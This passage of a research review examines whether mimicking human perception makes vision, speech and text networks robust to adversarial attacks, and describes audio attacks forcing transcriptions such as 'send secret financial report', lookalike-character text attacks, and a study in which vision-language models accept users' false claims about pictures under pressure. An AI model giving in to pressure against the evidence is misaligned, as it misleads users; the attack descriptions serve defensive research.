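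- To new tasks. Shao and colleagues measured the robustness of their brain-guided networks by ImageNet classification, and the group's earlier captioning test is one of very few on a different task.
- To new senses, such as hearing. Here researchers have usually built a new human model for the new sense instead of reusing one from vision.

The gains may extend to other tasks because some limits of perception apply whatever a person is doing. Nobody can hear a very quiet tone next to a loud one, whether they are following a conversation or listening to music. A component that removes such sounds would take away one way to hide an attack in every task.

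The gains may not extend to other tasks and senses, because designers fit a human model to one task, a few observers and one set of stimuli. Shao and colleagues' main fMRI analysis, for example, used one person looking at photographs. A model that suits one task can also hurt performance on another. Blurring the outer parts of a picture matters little for naming a dog in the middle, but it could make a street sign in the corner unreadable. A model may also match the human data for the wrong reasons, and then there is little reason to expect it to match people on anything else.

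### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often a good fit picks out the wrong model. They used 4.5 million odd-one-out judgements about photographs of 1,854 objects. Researchers often don't compare a network's own description of each picture with such judgements directly. They first fit a table of weights, W, that stretches and mixes the network's features until its choices match people's as closely as possible. If x_a is the network's description of picture a, the similarity of two pictures and the probability that a is the odd one out are

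$$S_{ab} = (x_a W)\cdot(x_b W), \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

where T sets how random the choices are. Suppose T is 1 and the similarities are 2 for lizard and fish, 1 for lizard and leaf, and 0 for fish and leaf. The network then picks the leaf 67% of the time, the fish 24% and the lizard 9%.

It is tempting to conclude that the network with the best predictions after fitting is the most human-like. Nobody can check this with real people, because nobody knows the true model of their minds. Avitan and Golan therefore put networks in the place of the people:

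1. They fitted 20 varied vision networks to the human judgements and set T so that each network's choices varied as much as people's do.
2. They used one of these networks to generate artificial judgements.
3. They fitted all 20 networks to the artificial judgements from scratch, then tested them on new pictures.
4. They checked whether the network that had produced the judgements also predicted them best.

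In 600 simulations for each amount of data, the method found the right network less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgements, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would find it 5% of the time.

The method repeatedly and wrongly picked one version of CLIP as the best model of judgements that other networks had produced. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help. With a larger set of 30 networks, the method identified even the kind of training behind the judgements only 73.7% of the time. Restricting W made the right network easier to identify, but it made all the networks worse at predicting people's choices.

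Two networks can make the same choices but be vulnerable to different attacks, because they rely on different features. Suppose one recognises animals by the texture of their fur and another by their outline. If people mostly separate animals from objects, fitting to their judgements will weight fur heavily in the first network and outlines in the second, and the networks' choices will be nearly identical. An attack that changes only the fur texture would fool only the first.

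Avitan and Golan did not test robustness, and they caution that their figures may not apply to brain recordings. Their simulations always included the true model among the candidates, which a study of real people never does, so in that respect they were too easy. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted AligNet's teacher with the same kind of fit, so the teacher's close match to people's choices is weak evidence that it would behave like a person on a new task.

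### Removing what people cannot hear

Speech recognition is the best-studied case outside vision. Speech recognisers usually start from a spectrogram, a table of how strong each frequency is in each short slice of time. An attacker can alter a recording with sounds that people can't hear, including quiet sounds masked (covered up) by a louder sound at a nearby frequency.

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, remove these sounds before recognition. They do not try to prevent adversarial examples altogether. Their aim is to force the attacker to make changes that a listener would notice. The filter multiplies each entry in the spectrogram by

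$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here S is the strength of the sound at time n and frequency k, and H is the level it must exceed for a person to hear it among the other sounds. With Φ at 0, the filter removes only sounds that people cannot hear, while higher settings also remove audible ones. A second filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contain little speech.

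The attacker knew about both filters and tried to get 50 recordings transcribed as "send secret financial report". The signal-to-noise ratio below compares the energy of the original recording with that of the attacker's changes. At 20 decibels (dB) the recording has 100 times the energy of the changes, at 0 dB the two are equal, and below that the changes have more.

| System | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
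|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary, with the changes hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise. That figure compares the hidden attack with attacks on the Φ = 12 filter, only two of which succeeded. With the filter set to match human hearing, the difference is 5.35 dB and every attack succeeded. Most of the measured gain therefore came from filtering out sounds that people can hear.

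The filter may still make attacks easier to notice, which the ratio does not measure. In a listening test with 355 people, the attacks on Dompteur were easy to tell from clean recordings and from attacks on the ordinary system. The attack may also have been weaker than it could be, because changing a sound changes which parts the filter removes, and the attacker's gradient calculation did not include this effect.

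The loss of accuracy started small and grew with the filter's strength. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) was 5.90% for the ordinary system, 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14. The frequency filter alone lowered the error rate to 5.55%.

Eisenhofer and colleagues also tested the ordinary system on recordings without the inaudible parts, and its error rate rose to 8.74%. The system may have been relying on sounds that people can't hear, much as image networks rely on fragile features. But these recordings were also unlike any in its training data, which could explain some of the rise.

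### Copying the ear and the auditory cortex

*Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah and Raj, 2024) compares several ways of turning sound into input for a speech recogniser. Shah and Raj, who also designed R-Blur, include their own feature, DoGSpec, which imitates lateral suppression, in which the response to one frequency weakens when neighbouring frequencies are present. DoGSpec subtracts the output of a wide filter from that of a narrow one centred on the same frequency, and needs no more computation than the standard feature.

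Closeness to human hearing does not explain how the features ranked under PGD. DoGSpec, which is modelled on hearing, did best, but a plain spectrogram came second, well ahead of four other features modelled on hearing. The standard feature, the log mel spectrogram, did worst, even though its mel scale comes from human judgements of pitch.

A second attack tried to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase. On the smaller of two networks, it succeeded fully against DoGSpec but needed roughly 19 times the noise energy it needed against the standard feature (a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.6 dB compared with 21.3 dB), enough for a listener to notice. The test used only ten recordings. Shah and Raj suspect gradient masking in another of their features, which imitates frequency masking, and they did not try a gradient-free attack on any of their features.

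DoGSpec had mixed effects on clean speech. In the larger network, it lowered the word error rate on English audiobooks from 3.66% to 3.12%, but raised it on recorded talks from 15.07% to 16.70% and on Spanish audiobooks from 6.20% to 6.43%. Its resistance to attack did not extend to ordinary noise, which harmed this network slightly more with DoGSpec than with the standard feature on all three datasets.

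*Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2021) uses a model of the auditory cortex in a version of the network that detects Amazon Alexa's wake word. The attacks were universal: one piece of noise had to work on many recordings. At the same level of distortion, they were always less effective against the network with the cortical model. This network missed the wake word as often as the ordinary one (5%) when allowed one false alarm an hour, but more often (10% against 7%) when allowed one every ten hours. The attack noise was audible, so the test does not show whether the defence works against changes that people would overlook.

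The random noise behind most of VOneNet's robustness in vision also improves robustness in hearing. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) adds noise to a model of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates frequencies. The noise made a word-recognition network more robust, and a moderate amount worked best. Some of the gain remained when the noise was switched off after training, so masking by randomness cannot explain all of it. This is the clearest case of a gain extending to another sense, but noise is not specific to human perception, and the test used only 100 recordings.

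Other work on hearing is closer to the brain-guided vision networks but did not test attacks. *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* tunes a sound network on brain recordings from individual listeners and reports better performance on other tasks. *Predictive Dynamics Improve Noise Robustness in a Deep Network Model* adds the kind of feedback the brain may use to predict its input. This feedback helped a network identify speech in several kinds of noise.

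### Robust networks and the auditory cortex

Avitan and Golan recommend testing models with stimuli on which the models disagree. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) did this for hearing in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*. They compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one as models of the human auditory cortex.

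A conference version, *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (2025), describes the design. Both networks recognised spoken words against background sounds. The researchers used each network's activity to predict the fMRI responses of 30 people to natural sounds, and the two did about equally well. Their predictions were so similar that natural sounds could not have separated them. The researchers then searched for a set of artificial sounds that minimised

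$$L = \sum_i \Big[ \mathrm{cov}(s_i, r_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{var}(s_i) - V_i\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{var}(r_i) - V_i\big)^2 \Big]$$

Here s_i and r_i are the ordinary and robust networks' predictions for a small piece of brain tissue, i. The first term makes the two sets of predictions unrelated. The other terms keep each set varied so that scanner noise doesn't drown out the responses. The target V_i was five times the variance for natural sounds.

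The search produced speech-like sounds, wavering tones and dense noise. Six new people then listened to them in the scanner. The robust network predicted their responses slightly better than it had for natural sounds, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to zero. In the 2026 version, the robust network did substantially better than the ordinary one in every region of the auditory cortex that the researchers tested.

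This is strong evidence that robust training can make a sound network more brain-like, as it seems to do for image networks in some tests. It does not show that copying the auditory cortex makes a network robust. The ordinary network may also have done worse here than it would on other unusual sounds, because the search used this particular network, and a search can easily push such a network into odd responses through details that listeners ignore. The conference version compared only one pair of networks.

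Results in vision are less consistent. According to *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), small image changes computed on robust networks carry over to other models and look meaningful, whereas ordinary networks are sensitive to directions of change that don't carry over. But *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that adversarial training made models that predict the human brain's visual responses more stable but less accurate.

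One failure does appear in both senses. People often could not recognise the metamers that Feather and colleagues made for sound networks either.

### Reading altered letters

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way images and sound can, but an attacker can swap letters for others that look like them. A spammer might replace the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а". A reader sees the same word, but many language systems give every character its own arbitrary code, so the codes for the two letters don't reflect their resemblance. The attack is limited by the requirement that people can still read the text, rather than by a budget ε.

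Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, found that people reliably recover the original text when letters are replaced with similar-looking ones, while language systems sometimes fail badly. Their defence models the first step of reading by drawing each character as a picture of 24 × 24 pixels and giving the network those 576 values instead of an arbitrary code. Similar-looking letters then have similar inputs, so a network that has learned the word "bank" is more likely to recognise it when one letter is replaced with a similar-looking one.

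The pictures made networks less vulnerable, but Eger and colleagues concluded that such defences needed more work. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) continued in this direction with a new way to generate altered text that people could read but that badly misled a neural classifier. According to its introduction, the attacker doesn't need to know the language.

The model of human perception suits this attack because the attack relies on what letters look like. For the same reason, the defence offers no obvious help against an attacker who replaces words with synonyms or rearranges a sentence. An attacker who knows the network could also look for characters that people read easily but whose pixel values differ greatly from those of the original letters.

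A fixed table that converts lookalike characters to ordinary letters would undo many of the same changes without any model of human reading. The pictures should work better than the table on characters the table lacks, and comparing the two on those characters would show how much the human model adds.

### Resisting persuasion is a different kind of robustness

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, so a user can try to mislead them with false claims about a picture. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, with 256 million to 10 billion weights, to see whether those with more brain-like vision resist this better.

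For each model, they measured how well its image-processing part predicted the fMRI responses of eight people in six groups of brain areas. They then made 6,400 false claims about pictures to each model, such as that a clearly visible dog was not there. If the model disagreed, they applied more pressure in a second message. The share of claims a model ended up accepting ranged from 3.7% to 99.5%.

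Models that better matched the early visual areas (V1 to V4) tended to accept fewer false claims, with a correlation of −0.44, which would explain about 19% of the variation between models. The correlation with similarity to the visual brain as a whole was weaker (−0.26) and not statistically significant.

Twelve models are too few to make the correlation of −0.44 reliable. Resampling the models gave a range from −0.74 to −0.03, which only just excludes zero. Randomly shuffling the scores produced a correlation this negative 7.1% of the time, and −0.44 was the strongest of six results. The link was strongest for claims that an object was missing (−0.60, p = 0.04). But that was the only one of 30 combinations of brain area and type of claim to pass the 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce one or two. It was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

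Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. All the claims were false, so a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score without using the picture. One model rejected every claim at the first attempt. Three others accepted exactly 80.7% at that stage, and two of those, which differ greatly in size, also had identical final scores. Some models may therefore have been responding more to the form of the question than to its content.

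Even a firm correlation would not show adversarial robustness in the sense of the earlier experiments, because nobody altered the pictures, there was no perturbation budget, and the prompts did not adapt to each model's weak points. A model can also represent the dog correctly and still agree that there isn't one, because training has made it too likely to agree with users, whereas an attack on the pixels changes the representation itself. Researchers could test whether the two kinds of robustness are linked by training a model's vision to match V1 more closely and seeing whether it then resists persuasion, pixel attacks, both or neither. Shah and colleagues propose this experiment for persuasion only.

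### An experiment that could decide the matter

An experiment with a single human model and a matched control could show whether human perception itself brings a general benefit:

1. The researchers choose one human model, such as a set of predicted responses from a late visual area, and publish all its settings before testing anything.
2. They use it to train a network to recognise objects, then freeze the network's internal features.
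3. They train a control network in the same way, replacing the brain responses with targets from a non-human source, such as another network that learned from images without human labels. Both sets of targets have the same size and noise, and both networks cost the same in money and computation, including the scanning. Two more networks get ordinary and adversarial training at the same cost.
4. A separate team picks tasks that the designers have not seen, such as counting objects, judging depth and reading signs. For each task, it trains a small final layer on top of the frozen features.
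5. Attackers with full knowledge of each system design an attack for it. They spend equal effort on every system and use the usual budgets.

The researchers would report clean and robust performance separately for each task, and they would need large test sets. With 1,000 images and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes nearly 10,000 images. Repeating the training from several starting points, with brain data from several people, would show whether the result depended on a lucky training run or on one person's unusual data.

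If the human-guided network beat its control on most of the unseen tasks, human perception would be providing a benefit that extends across tasks. If the two tied and both beat ordinary training, any sufficiently rich training target would do, and engineers could use the cheapest. If the human-guided network won only at recognising objects, its advantage would be specific to the task it was built for. The same design would work for hearing, with speech recognition as the training task and identifying speakers or musical instruments among the unseen ones.
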